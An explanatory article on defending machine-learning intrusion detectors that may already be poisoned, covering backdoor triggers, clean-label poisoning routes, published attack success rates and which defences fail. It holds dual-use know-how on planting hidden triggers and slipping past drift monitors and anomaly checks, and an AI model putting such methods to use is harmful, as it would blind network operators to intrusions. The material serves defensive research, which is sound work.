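# Defending intrusion detectors whose machine-learning model may already be poisoned

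## What is a machine-learning intrusion detector, and what does poisoning do to it?

An intrusion detector watches network traffic or files and flags attacks. Many detectors use signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. Others use a machine-learning model, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious traffic from benign traffic. Researchers have studied machine-learning detection for at least 35 years, as Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, and several commercial security products now include it.

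Learning from examples exposes a detector to a new kind of attack called poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model's data, labels, training code or weights before anyone uses it. The most troublesome form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The detector then classifies malicious traffic with the trigger as benign but handles all other traffic correctly. The model therefore passes its usual tests, and a defender who missed the tampering is left running it.

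### How traffic becomes model input

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which is the content being sent. A model needs a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so software has to convert the packets into such a list.

The most common way to turn traffic into features is to group the packets of one connection into a flow and compute statistics over it. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) used the protocol, the duration, the number of packets and bytes, and the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of packet lengths and of the gaps between packets. Most of these were computed separately for each direction. Some detectors also combine several connections. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) started from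 the connection logs of Zeek, a widely used network monitoring tool, and combined all connections that one internal machine made within 30 seconds. Its features include the number of distinct outside addresses the machine contacted, which helps to expose scanning.

The alternative is to feed the model raw bytes. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) turned each byte of a traffic session into one grey pixel and cut or padded the result to an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A neural network of the kind used to classify photographs then classified these images as benign or malicious. The choice of input matters to a defender because an analyst can ask whether "duration" should influence a verdict, but pixel 412 has no such plain meaning.

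### Training and logits

A two-class detector classifies each input as benign or malicious. Its developers collect samples, label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Høyheim and colleagues, for example, trained a small network with 121 input features and about 10,500 weights. Only about 60,000 of the roughly 1.9 million flows in their dataset were malicious, an imbalance that is normal in security data.

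Inside the model, each class receives a raw score, the logit, before the model turns scores into probabilities. With logits m for malicious and b for benign,

probability of malicious = e^m / (e^m + e^b).

If m is 3 and b is 1, the probability is 0.88, and a detector with its threshold at 0.5 raises an alert. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits also preserve detail that is hard to see in probabilities. Differences of 8 and 12 give nearly identical probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.99999, but the model is much further from changing its answer at 12. Some defences therefore monitor logits as well as verdicts.

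### Concept drift and retraining

Deployed models age. People install new applications, operators change their services, and attackers change their tools. Concept drift is the name for such change over time in legitimate or malicious traffic, which makes a trained model less accurate. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, define it through the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y:

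P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x).

A popular new video service changes P(x), the mix of traffic the detector receives, and may cause false alarms. If attackers start communicating in a pattern that used to be harmless, P(y|x) changes, meaning the same input should now get a different label.

How much accuracy a detector loses to drift depends heavily on the data used to test it. Zha and colleagues trained a detector on older data from CICIDS-2017, a public benchmark, and tested it on newer data. The share of attacks it caught fell from 99.99% to 29% when only part of the traffic drifted, and from 99.98% to 40% when all of it did. On traffic from a real company network, the same design fell only from 95% to 89%. This result comes from one company, but it suggests that the benchmark splits make drift look more abrupt than it often is.

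Operators respond by retraining the model. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including training a new model from scratch as each batch of data arrives and adjusting the existing model without resetting its weights. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) examines another option, retraining only when a separate monitor detects drift. Retraining on recent data alone is not enough. When Zha and colleagues trained a model on only the newer part of CICIDS-2017, it caught fewer than 1% of the older attacks.

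Retraining also exposes the model to poisoning again, because every round uses new data. Samples from a new application and samples prepared by an attacker may both differ from the model's earlier training data. Yudin and colleagues point out that a process that collects such unfamiliar samples for retraining can collect the attacker's too.

### Evasion, accuracy-lowering poisoning and backdoors

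In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious input until the trained model misclassifies it. This exploits errors that remain after normal training, without changing the model. Poisoning happens during training and creates errors the model would not otherwise have.

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. NIST observes that the usual performance measures tend to reveal such attacks because they degrade the model so badly. Other poisoning targets only a few chosen samples.

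A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can decide later which malicious traffic should carry the trigger. It also requires more of the attacker, who has to influence how the model is made and then place the trigger in live traffic. The trigger has to be rare in normal operation, as NIST notes, or it would disturb ordinary results and make users suspicious. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan" and a trigger a "watermark." Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, uses "trojan" only for direct tampering with the model's weights.

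Training data can be poisoned in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker labels malicious samples containing the trigger as benign. A careful reviewer could in principle find these false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the trigger appears only in samples that really are benign, so there are no false labels to find. The model still learns to treat the trigger as evidence of benign traffic, because the two occur together in the training data. When a malicious flow later carries the trigger, that evidence can outweigh everything else and push the benign logit above the malicious one.

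Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but NIST considers them more realistic. For instance, attackers can often submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

Attackers can succeed by poisoning a very small share of the training data. Severi and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training points of a botnet detector built from decision trees, and up to 70% of malicious test points with the trigger then passed as benign. At 1%, the figure reached 95%. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) also reports successful attacks that poisoned 1% or less of the data, using only benign traffic. These results do not hold for every design. When Severi and colleagues used features produced by an auto-encoder, a network that learns a compressed description of the data, the attack's success rate was under 7% with 1% of the data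 poisoned and 63% with 10% poisoned.

### The basic measures, and what they miss

Four counts describe a detector's results on labelled test flows. True positives (TP) are malicious flows it flags and false negatives (FN) are malicious flows it lets through. True negatives (TN) are benign flows it lets through, and false positives (FP) are benign flows it flags.

In an invented example, a detector is tested on 10,000 flows without the trigger, 9,500 benign and 500 malicious. It flags 60 benign flows by mistake and misses 40 malicious ones. When it is then tested on 100 malicious flows that carry the trigger, it misses 80.

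| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows, without the trigger | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 460 / 500 = 92% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60 / 9,500 = 0.6% |
| Attack success rate | triggered malicious flows classified as benign / all triggered malicious flows | 80 / 100 = 80% |

Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or the "true positive rate". The same formulas also measure how well a defence detects triggers. A "positive" is then an input that carries the trigger, and a false positive is an untriggered input that the defence rejects.

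Detection rate and false positive rate both depend on the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious flow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

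Accuracy is a weak measure even without an attacker. A program that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate on the invented test, because 95% of the flows are benign. One neural network that Severi and colleagues trained on botnet traffic was 99.9% accurate before any poisoning but missed about 11% of the malicious samples.

A backdoor can escape every measure computed on ordinary flows. Suppose a model with no backdoor gives exactly the same scores as the invented detector on the 10,000 ordinary flows. Its accuracy, detection rate, false positive rate and AUC are then identical, as is anything else computed from those flows, because the two models differ only on inputs that the test does not contain. A larger test of the same kind hardly helps. If the trigger appears by accident in one flow per million, a test of 10,000 flows will contain an average of 0.01 flows with the trigger.

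If the 100 triggered flows happened to be in the test, accuracy would fall to 9,920 out of 10,100, or 98.2%, which an operator might attribute to drift. The detection rate would fall more noticeably, from 92% to 80%. But to run that test on purpose, the defender would need malicious flows containing the trigger, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

The 80% may also include flows that would have passed without poisoning, because a detector that misses 8% of ordinary attacks would probably have passed about eight of the 100 anyway. Severi and colleagues therefore count only samples that a clean model classifies correctly. If the eight are among the 80 that passed, excluding them leaves 72 successes out of 92, or 78%.

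Published experiments have produced results much like the invented case. Yudin and colleagues tested eight poisoned traffic models with accuracies between 97.2% and 99.5% and attack success rates between 77% and 86%. They had kept only models on which the attack worked more than 75% of the time, so these figures describe working backdoors and don't measure how often poisoning succeeds. Bachl and colleagues measured accuracies of about 99% or higher on two datasets, with backdoors that worked almost every time.

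One of the poisoned models tested by Høyheim and colleagues classified 99.3% of flows without the trigger correctly, and it recognised 91% of the malicious ones. When the trigger was added to the test flows, the model recognised only 5% of the malicious flows. Its overall accuracy was still 97.8% because so few of the flows were malicious.

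## How can a model be poisoned without its owner seeing it?

A detector's owner usually controls only part of the process that produced it. Other people may have collected the training data, labelled it, written the training software or trained the model. Each contribution gives an attacker a possible way in. The worst-case threat model covers all of them by assuming that the attacker poisoned the detector "through an out-of-band mechanism," in the words of Yudin and colleagues.

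### What "out-of-band" means

The term "out of band" comes from communications. NIST's glossary entry *out of band* applies it to information that travels through a separate channel. In security work, that channel normally belongs to the defender. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), part of a public catalogue of attack methods and countermeasures, recommends encrypted phone lines, satellite links and similar paths that let staff coordinate when intruders may control the main network. Yudin and colleagues instead use the term for an attacker's path that the defender does not watch.

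Out-of-band poisoning is poisoning by a route outside the data and steps the defender monitors. Whether a route counts therefore depends on the defender. If a company inspects every training sample but installs software libraries unchecked, a poisoned library is out of band, but a poisoned sample is not. If a poisoned sample passes inspection, the company has the same problem and also has to treat the model as already poisoned.

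Yudin and colleagues do not model how the poisoning happens. They allow that samples with the trigger were present at first training, or arrived in an earlier retraining round, where they looked like concept drift. For their experiments, they planted the backdoors themselves by clean-label poisoning. But "already poisoned" covers many more cases. The attacker may also have been able to change labels, weights or code, and may be able to poison the next version. The owner may or may not still have the poisoned data.

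### Standard names for the attacker's access

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. With *training data control*, the attacker can insert or modify training samples. Under a *label limit*, the attacker cannot choose those samples' labels. *Model control* is control of the weights, and *source code control* is control of the source code, including third-party libraries used in training. With *testing data control*, the attacker can alter the trained model's inputs.

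According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, although an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor. An attacker can control an intrusion detector's testing data more easily than its training data, because the attacker produces the malicious traffic.

The table matches common routes to these names.

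| Route | What the attacker controls, in NIST's terms |
|---|---|
| Model bought or downloaded | Model; often also training data and source code |
| Public dataset | Training data, with or without a label limit |
| Shared threat feed | Training data, usually with a label limit |
| Earlier retraining round | Training data; labels too if the attacker can edit stored samples |
| Training code and libraries | Source code |
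| Direct change to weights | Model |
| Insider | Any of these, depending on the person's job |

### Models bought or downloaded

An outside supplier can hide the most from a model's owner. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which proposes a way to inspect image classifiers, assumes an attacker who chooses the model's architecture, trains it by any method and delivers it as an executable program, along with a few clean samples to test it with. The buyer sees correct answers on those samples but doesn't see the training data or the training code, and may not see the weights either.

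An owner who trains a model on poisoned data is better placed than one who buys a finished model. *NNoculation* (2020), also about image classifiers, points out that the owner who trains the model has the whole training set, including the poisoned samples, but doesn't know which ones they are. The buyer has only a small set of clean samples, and so can't use a defence that searches the training data.

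Adapting a downloaded model to local traffic may not remove a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first work on backdoors in image classifiers found they could survive transfer learning, the retraining of an existing model for a new task. It also describes backdoors built into a model's architecture, for example into the functions that connect its layers. An owner who checked only for unusual weights could miss a backdoor of this kind.

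Researchers disagree about how common this route is for intrusion detectors. Severi and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was rapidly becoming obsolete in cybersecurity because security companies were growing reluctant to trust outside models and training platforms. In the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, Reese and colleagues describe many organisations as dependent on models from vendors and public repositories, with little or no view of the original training. The two positions are partly about different organisations. A security vendor that trains its own models avoids this route, but its customers still receive a finished model whose training they did not see.

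### Public datasets

Researchers and companies often train on data that someone else has published. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this against an intrusion detector by uploading a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or by posting a copy of a well-known dataset on a site that imitates the original. Either way, the attacker can control the traffic and its labels. The researchers also mention that an attacker could infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data for others, and so control the labels without publishing a dataset.

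Attackers can also poison a large dataset whose files are spread over many web servers. Reese and colleagues describe work on this, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. When one of the servers' domain names expires, whoever buys it can change the part of the dataset stored there. Developers may keep downloading from the address because it was trustworthy when the dataset appeared. This is mainly a danger for models that learn from huge amounts of web material. Traffic datasets tend to come as a few files from one institution, so a false copy seems the more likely problem for them.

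An owner who downloads a training dataset can see every sample and label. If the original publisher provides a checksum, comparing the download with it exposes an altered copy, but not poison that was already in the original. Reading the samples may not reveal that poison either when the labels are correct.

### Shared threat feeds and their labels

Security teams exchange samples of malware and malicious traffic through shared services, and many also use these services to label their training data. For example, Yudin and colleagues experimented on Android apps, treating an app as benign if no antivirus engine on the VirusTotal service flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. Anyone who trains a model this way depends on submissions from strangers and on the engines' verdicts.

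A submitter who cannot change the labels on samples, a restriction NIST calls a label limit, can still choose which samples to submit. The detector's owner receives a sample and a label that may well be correct, but doesn't learn why the sample was made. A harmless program written to teach models a false association looks much like any other harmless program.

*PCAP-Backdoor* assumes a similar division for network traffic. The victim gets its malicious samples from trusted sources but accepts benign traffic from outside, including some from a device the attacker controls. Vetting only the malicious samples, which look more dangerous, therefore does not stop this attacker.

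### An earlier retraining round

Poisoned training data can also come from the owner's own network. In the attack that Severi and colleagues study, the attacker controls one or a few machines on the monitored network and makes them produce chosen patterns of connections. If the owner later collects that traffic as benign training data, the next model learns from it, so the attacker needs no access to the training system. The attack works only if the traffic enters the training set labelled as benign, and it fails if analysts have already recognised the machines as infected.

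Drift monitoring gives limited protection. Many drift detectors track increases in the model's error rate, but Yudin and colleagues note that an attacker can prepare poisoned samples that the current model still classifies correctly. These samples don't raise the error rate. Other detectors compare whole batches of new traffic with old traffic, and a few poisoned samples can go unnoticed in a batch that has changed for innocent reasons. The owner sees a new application appear on the network and retraining restore accuracy, as expected.

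NIST describes a related attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the plant's normal readings shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept those signals, so it later misses real attacks.

Some systems keep a store of old samples and mix them into every update so that the model does not forget earlier attacks. Ariffin (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, considers an attacker who can edit this store, either by breaking into it or by compromising the labelling process that feeds it. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights. Because the store persists between updates, one change can affect every later version of the model. An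 owner who inspects each new batch of traffic but never rechecks the stored samples would miss the change.

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, observe that frequent retraining, combined with sharing across network domains, gives attackers more places to act. In federated learning, one form of such sharing, several organisations train a common model by sending weight updates to a server while keeping their data to themselves. A participant can submit a malicious update without the others seeing the data behind it. NIST reports that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the compromised participants keep taking part regularly, though some last longer.

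### Training code and software dependencies

Training software relies on libraries that the owner did not write. NIST's examples of an attacker controlling source code include changes to third-party libraries and to the random number generator. The generator affects training because many procedures shuffle samples or switch off parts of the network at random. Researchers have shown that an attacker who manipulates this randomness can lower a model's accuracy on chosen classes. NIST describes this as an attack on accuracy, without a trigger, but it shows that a model can be poisoned even when the training data contains no bad samples.

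Inspecting the data won't reveal poisoning that comes from the training library, because the samples are clean and the labels are correct. The company's own code may also be unchanged. Retraining with the same library repeats the poisoning. NIST considers this kind of attack hard to prevent. Methods for verifying other kinds of software might be adapted, but the randomness in machine learning makes a program's correct behaviour harder to specify.

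### Direct changes to the weights

An attacker with access to a finished model can alter it without the original training data. Reese and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers generated artificial data from the model and used that data to retrain it with a backdoor.

If the model file is replaced after training, the owner can't detect the change by checking the training data, code and log, which are all still in order. The owner can detect it by comparing the file now running with a cryptographic fingerprint recorded immediately after training. A fingerprint recorded after the change doesn't help, because it matches the replacement file.

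Hosting a model may let more people reach its file. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's AI service and in Hugging Face, a large public repository and hosting platform. On Hugging Face, the researchers gained unauthorised access to both public and private models. Reese and colleagues warn that such weaknesses would let an attacker begin to modify the models. They don't consider a private server safe by default, because an intruder in the company's network could also modify the models.

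### Insiders

Employees and contractors may already have permission to edit data, code or weights, so an insider does not have to bypass the controls that keep outsiders away. The owner may see the whole action in the logs, including who did it, and still mistake it for ordinary work, because data engineers routinely delete and relabel samples.

Most of the insider cases Reese and colleagues list concern theft. Former Tesla engineers were accused of taking driver-assistance code, and US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. These cases are evidence that insiders can reach valuable model files and code, but not that anyone altered a model.

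### Documented incidents

Attackers have placed malicious files in a public model repository. Reese and colleagues describe them as models that execute code, so the danger was to the computer that loaded the file. They state that the models contained no hidden triggers, and the incident is not poisoning in the sense used here. It would still matter to a company that downloads a detector, because it shows that criminals consider model repositories a useful way to reach victims. The same report mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered language model under a name resembling a legitimate one.

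The ByteDance case comes closer to tampering with training. An intern there allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Reese and colleagues take this from Reuters, which cited a Chinese news source, and they caution that information is limited. If the account is right, a junior employee had enough access to interfere with a large company's training, though nothing in the account suggests a backdoor.

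There is better evidence that attackers poison shared security data. NIST cites a case where someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, causing VirusTotal to misclassify that family. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. NIST describes no secret trigger in any of these cases. All three systems updated themselves on new input after release, and the attackers relied on that. Of the ways to poison an intrusion detector, retraining and threat feeds therefore have the clearest precedents.

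The evidence that a compromised software library can plant a backdoor in a model comes from experiments. Neither NIST's list of real poisoning cases nor Reese and colleagues' survey of threats includes a case of this.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote of backdoors that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild." They had applied TrojAI's detection methods to models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They add that this is no guarantee of safety, because the incentive to plant backdoors will grow as more systems depend on AI.

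This should give the owner of an intrusion detector a fair amount of reassurance that such attacks are not common at present, since a common practice would probably have left some trace by now. NIST also says that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires control over the training process. But a search of public repositories is weak evidence about the private models that companies run on their own traffic. Reese and colleagues also found that detection methods often fail when moved from one type of model to another, so a negative result is only as reliable as the method used. And a successful backdoor produces no alert. Its victim would find an intrusion that the detector missed, which also happens with detectors nobody has tampered with.

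The worst-case threat model is a precaution against an attack that researchers can carry out but nobody has publicly documented against a deployed intrusion detector.

### How little poison is needed

Two sets of experiments on network traffic give an idea of the quantities. Both used clean-label poisoning.

Severi and colleagues worked mainly with CTU-13, a public collection of traffic from a university network. They used its recording of the Neris botnet, a group of infected machines under an attacker's control. The recording has about nine million connections. They trained two kinds of detector, one built from decision trees and one neural network. They gave the attacker a small amount of clean labelled data resembling the victim's, and let the attacker add connections but not remove any.

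*PCAP-Backdoor* used two datasets, one from a simulated industrial pump system and one from nine internet-connected devices like those found in homes. In most tests, its attacker altered raw packets from a single device. The attacker had no access to the software that turns packets into features.

| Experiment | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Performance without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
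| Severi and colleagues, decision trees, Neris | 0.1% | up to 70% | average F1 change below 0.037 |
| Same detector | 1% | 95% | as above |
| Severi and colleagues, neural network with auto-encoder features, Neris | 1% | 7% | F1 change 0.003 |
| Same detector | 10% | 63% | F1 change 0.007 |
| *PCAP-Backdoor*, flooding of industrial devices | 2% | 98% | no figure at this share |
| *PCAP-Backdoor*, fuzzing | 2% | 92% | accuracy at least 99%, with 10% poisoned |
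| *PCAP-Backdoor*, Mirai botnet | 2% | 39% | no figure at this share |

The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. Before poisoning, it was 0.96 for the decision trees and 0.93 for the neural network. Poisoning changed it by at most 0.037 on average over many settings. An operator might notice a drop of that size, but retraining also shifts the score, and the operator has no unpoisoned version of the model for comparison.

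The attack's success depends a good deal on the detector and the traffic. With 0.5% or more of the data poisoned, all three of Severi and colleagues' trigger types succeeded more than 80% of the time against the decision trees. Against the neural network, one of them reached only about 40%. Success also varied noticeably between repeated runs. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, fuzzing, an attack that sends a device malformed input, was easy to disguise, while Mirai traffic mostly stayed detectable. The paper attributes this to the small Mirai dataset, in which each device contributed relatively few packets.

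*PCAP-Backdoor* also compares its method with relabelling malicious samples as benign. The attacker had to relabel 15% to 80% of the samples, depending on the attack, to get all the malicious traffic past the detector. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because relabelling had to work every time and without a trigger, but the difference is still very large.

Percentages hide how small the numbers are. Ariffin's training set, taken from the CICIDS-2017 benchmark, has 683,167 flows:

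0.1% × 683,167 ≈ 683 flows.

Those 683 would be among 523,263 benign flows. Spelter and colleagues report working backdoors on another dataset with 0.001% of the training data poisoned. The same percentage here would be about seven flows.

Counts like this need care because papers count different things. Severi and colleagues count their detector's 30-second records, one for each machine and destination port, and a single record can combine many connections. An attacker could still produce them quickly, since one machine using one port would generate 683 records in under six hours. Percentages lose their meaning in a small dataset. In one of the team's tests, on telling chat from video traffic, 0.1% of the training set was a single record.

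An owner could try to find the poisoned samples by inspection. Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 flows drawn at random from Ariffin's training set, with 683 poisoned. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

So the analyst would more likely than not have a poisoned flow on the screen. Recognising a clean-label sample is another matter.

Automatic searches did poorly too. Severi and colleagues ran an isolation forest, a standard program for finding unusual samples, on data that was 1% poisoned. They had trained it on a clean tenth of the training set, which is more help than many owners would have. Its area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.045 and 0.099, where a perfect detector would score 1. They also found that the poisoning shifted the overall distribution of the connection records by less than the ordinary difference between the benign training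 and test traffic.

*PCAP-Backdoor* tried activation clustering, which groups inputs by the activity they cause inside the neural network. Traffic with the trigger was supposed to form its own group, but it was spread across the groups. These are only two methods, and both teams were presenting attacks, so neither had much reason to tune the defence.

The attacks would probably also be harder outside the laboratory. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, might not allow some of the connections they generated. Connections that depend on each other can also fall into different 30-second windows, which disturbs the pattern. Both teams chose which samples entered the training set, whereas a real attacker would depend on the owner collecting and keeping enough of the right traffic.

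## What can the defender still trust?

A defender who assumes the detector is already poisoned may still have old traffic, the model file, the model's scores, and analysts who know the network. What a defence can achieve depends on which of these the attacker could not reach.

### The threat model as a game

The worst case can be modeled as a two-player game. The attacker first chooses a poisoned model and a trigger. The defender then receives the model, but not the trigger, and has to stop attacks that carry the trigger.

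| Symbol | Meaning | Does the defender know it? |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | An input, such as one flow, and its true label | x always, y only for some inputs |
| f | The poisoned model, with logits f_b(x) for benign and f_m(x) for malicious | At least its verdicts |
| T | The change that adds the trigger and turns x into T(x) | No |
| R | The reference set, n samples the defender believes to be clean | Yes |
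| z₁, z₂, … | The stream of live inputs | Yes, without labels |
| D | A filter that accepts or rejects each z | The defender designs it |
| f′ | A repaired model | The defender produces it |

The model classifies x as benign when f_b(x) is larger than f_m(x). The attacker wants two things to hold:

P[f(x) = y] ≈ the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model,

P[f(T(x)) = benign | y = malicious] ≥ a,

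where a is the attack success rate the attacker needs, for example 0.8. T cannot be just any change, because the altered traffic must still reach its target and do its work. Yudin and colleagues, for instance, put their triggers only in packet payloads, so that the headers stayed valid.

The defender can win by filtering inputs or by repairing the model. A good filter D rejects most inputs T(x) and accepts nearly all others. A good repair produces a model f′ with a low attack success rate and about the same clean accuracy as f. The filter leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to run as long as the model does. In Yudin and colleagues' version of the game, the stream also contains samples that reflect concept drift, and the filter should let these through to the next retraining while keeping triggered ones out.

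The game is the same however f was poisoned. The defender may not know whether f has a backdoor. *SCR* (2026), which looks for poisoned images in training data, assumes the defender doesn't know whether the data was poisoned, how much of it was affected, what the trigger looks like or which class it favours.

Published threat models differ mostly in what they assume the defender has. In *SCR*, the defender has all the training data, controls the training and has a small set of labelled clean samples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes the defender has the model's parameters and a small reference set from the same distribution as the training data. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) considers two defenders, one with a few samples containing the true trigger and one with only a few clean samples.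 The defender in *ODPure* (2026) has the least, since it can only send queries to the model and has no reference set.

### What is lost when each element goes

A defender who still has the poisoned training set can use it as evidence without trusting it, because the method of Høyheim and colleagues works only on data that contains the trigger. Someone who downloaded a finished model without any such data can't use the method.

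**Training data.** Without the data, the defender can't remove poisoned samples and retrain. If the data is available but suspect, the defender has to find the poisoned samples first, because retraining on all of it would reproduce the backdoor.

**Labels.** If the labels can't be trusted, the defender can't measure accuracy properly, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled flow counts as an error. Wrong labels also weaken methods that need examples of one class. For example, Yudin and colleagues test a network input by replacing parts of it with values from malware samples, which works less well if some of those samples are benign. To set a false-alarm threshold, the defender only needs to know that the samples are ordinary traffic without the trigger.

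**Training code.** A compromised training library rules out both full retraining and fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a small dataset. The defender can still set chosen weights to zero, because that requires no training.

**Architecture.** Reese and colleagues left architecture backdoors out of TrojAI's tests because a buyer can find them fairly easily by comparing the network's definition with the published design and asking for an explanation of any differences. A buyer who can't see the definition can't make this comparison, and removing weights may then do little against such a backdoor.

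**Weights.** The defender starts the game without trusted weights, but still needs access to them to prune the model (remove parts of it), fine-tune it or trace how a feature influences the verdict. Without access, the defender can still filter inputs.

A defender who can see the model's logits can measure how far an input's score moves under noise, which is the signal Yudin and colleagues use. A defender who sees only verdicts can count how often the verdict changes, but this is a coarser measure. In their network example, stronger noise changed the verdict on a triggered sample more often than on a drifting one. Logits come from the suspect model, however, so a supplier who controls the whole program, rather than just the training data, could make it return false ones.

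The defender has to trust the machine that checks the model, because an attacker who controls that machine can turn every "reject" into "accept", and no detection method can prevent that. TrojAI's evaluators faced a related problem when they had to run other teams' detection software on government computers. They ran each submission in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the rest of the system, with its network connection cut. The same arrangement would suit a defender who has to load an untrusted model file.

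The reference set is the remaining element, and most of the methods below depend on it.

### Must anything remain trusted?

Suppose two companies have identical detectors, training data and live traffic. Both detectors classify large uploads to an outside address as benign if the uploads carry a certain pattern. At one company, the uploads come from a backup program that the staff installed, while at the other, an attacker who poisoned the detector is stealing data through uploads that look exactly like those backups.

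A procedure that uses only the model, the data and the traffic receives the same input at both companies, so it must give the same answer at both (or the same odds of each answer, if it involves chance), and that answer is wrong at one of them. To do better, the defender needs information that differs between the companies, such as a reliable inventory of installed software.

Real detectors come close to this. Bachl and colleagues plotted how their models' verdicts depended on each feature and found that one model relied heavily on the average time-to-live (TTL), a counter in each packet that limits how many routers can forward it. The model learned this because attack and normal traffic happened to have different TTL values in the dataset, not because anyone had planted it. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated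 features, and they leave that judgement to an analyst.

Bachl and colleagues consider such shortcuts unwanted whatever their origin, because an attacker could exploit them. That is sensible for TTL, which is a weak sign of whether traffic is harmful, but at the first company it would mean blocking the backups. Deciding which shortcuts are acceptable again takes knowledge from outside the model.

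Methods that work without trusted data are a better test of the argument. *ODPure* protects models that locate objects in images. It uses only the current input, which it corrupts in several ways before looking for a consensus among the results. This assumes that corruption disturbs a trigger more than it disturbs a real object. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) has several trainers repeat the training, so the buyer doesn't have to trust any one of them. This assumes that the trainers aren't working together, and if they all receive the same poisoned dataset, they may all produce the same backdoor.

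TrojAI's weight analysis can check a model without running any inputs through it, but it first has to be trained on other models known to be clean or poisoned. Early rounds of the programme supplied many such models, but some later rounds supplied only one of each. A company with a single custom-built detector may have no comparable model that it knows to be clean.

So the trusted element can be a dataset, an analyst's knowledge, another model, or an assumption about the attacker. Assumptions are harder to verify. A company can compare a file with a fingerprint recorded earlier, but it has no similar test for whether two trainers colluded.

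### What the published methods need

The table covers methods designed for or tested on intrusion detectors, along with the more general ones from TrojAI.

| Method | Access to the model | Data | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues, input filter | Logits and feature-importance scores | Labelled malware samples; clean samples to set the threshold | The malware labels and the clean samples |
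| Bachl and colleagues, plots of feature influence | Outputs | Traffic samples | An expert's view of which features should matter |
| Bachl and colleagues, pruning of random forests | The decision trees themselves | Validation set without the trigger | The validation set |
| Høyheim and colleagues, detection and repair | Weights; activation functions made of straight-line pieces | Data with and without the trigger | An analyst's judgement, and that the largest group of samples is normal |
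| Spelter and colleagues, comparison with a baseline model | Outputs, and the architecture to copy | Small vetted subset | The vetted subset |
| Spelter and colleagues, pruning and fine-tuning | Weights and internal activity | Inputs with the suspected trigger; new clean data | The clean data and the training code |
| Spelter and colleagues, cleaning the dataset | None beyond the search for the trigger | Original training data | The samples that remain, and the training code |
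| Reese and colleagues, weight analysis | Weights | None during the check; models of known status beforehand | The status of those models |
| Reese and colleagues, DUBIOUS input filter | Outputs such as logits | Known clean samples | The clean samples |

In TrojAI's basic setting, the defender gets a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. In the repair rounds, the evaluators could also supply some data, which might be clean or poisoned, labelled or unlabelled. "Model-only" therefore describes the minimum a defender gets in TrojAI, and several TrojAI methods need more than that.

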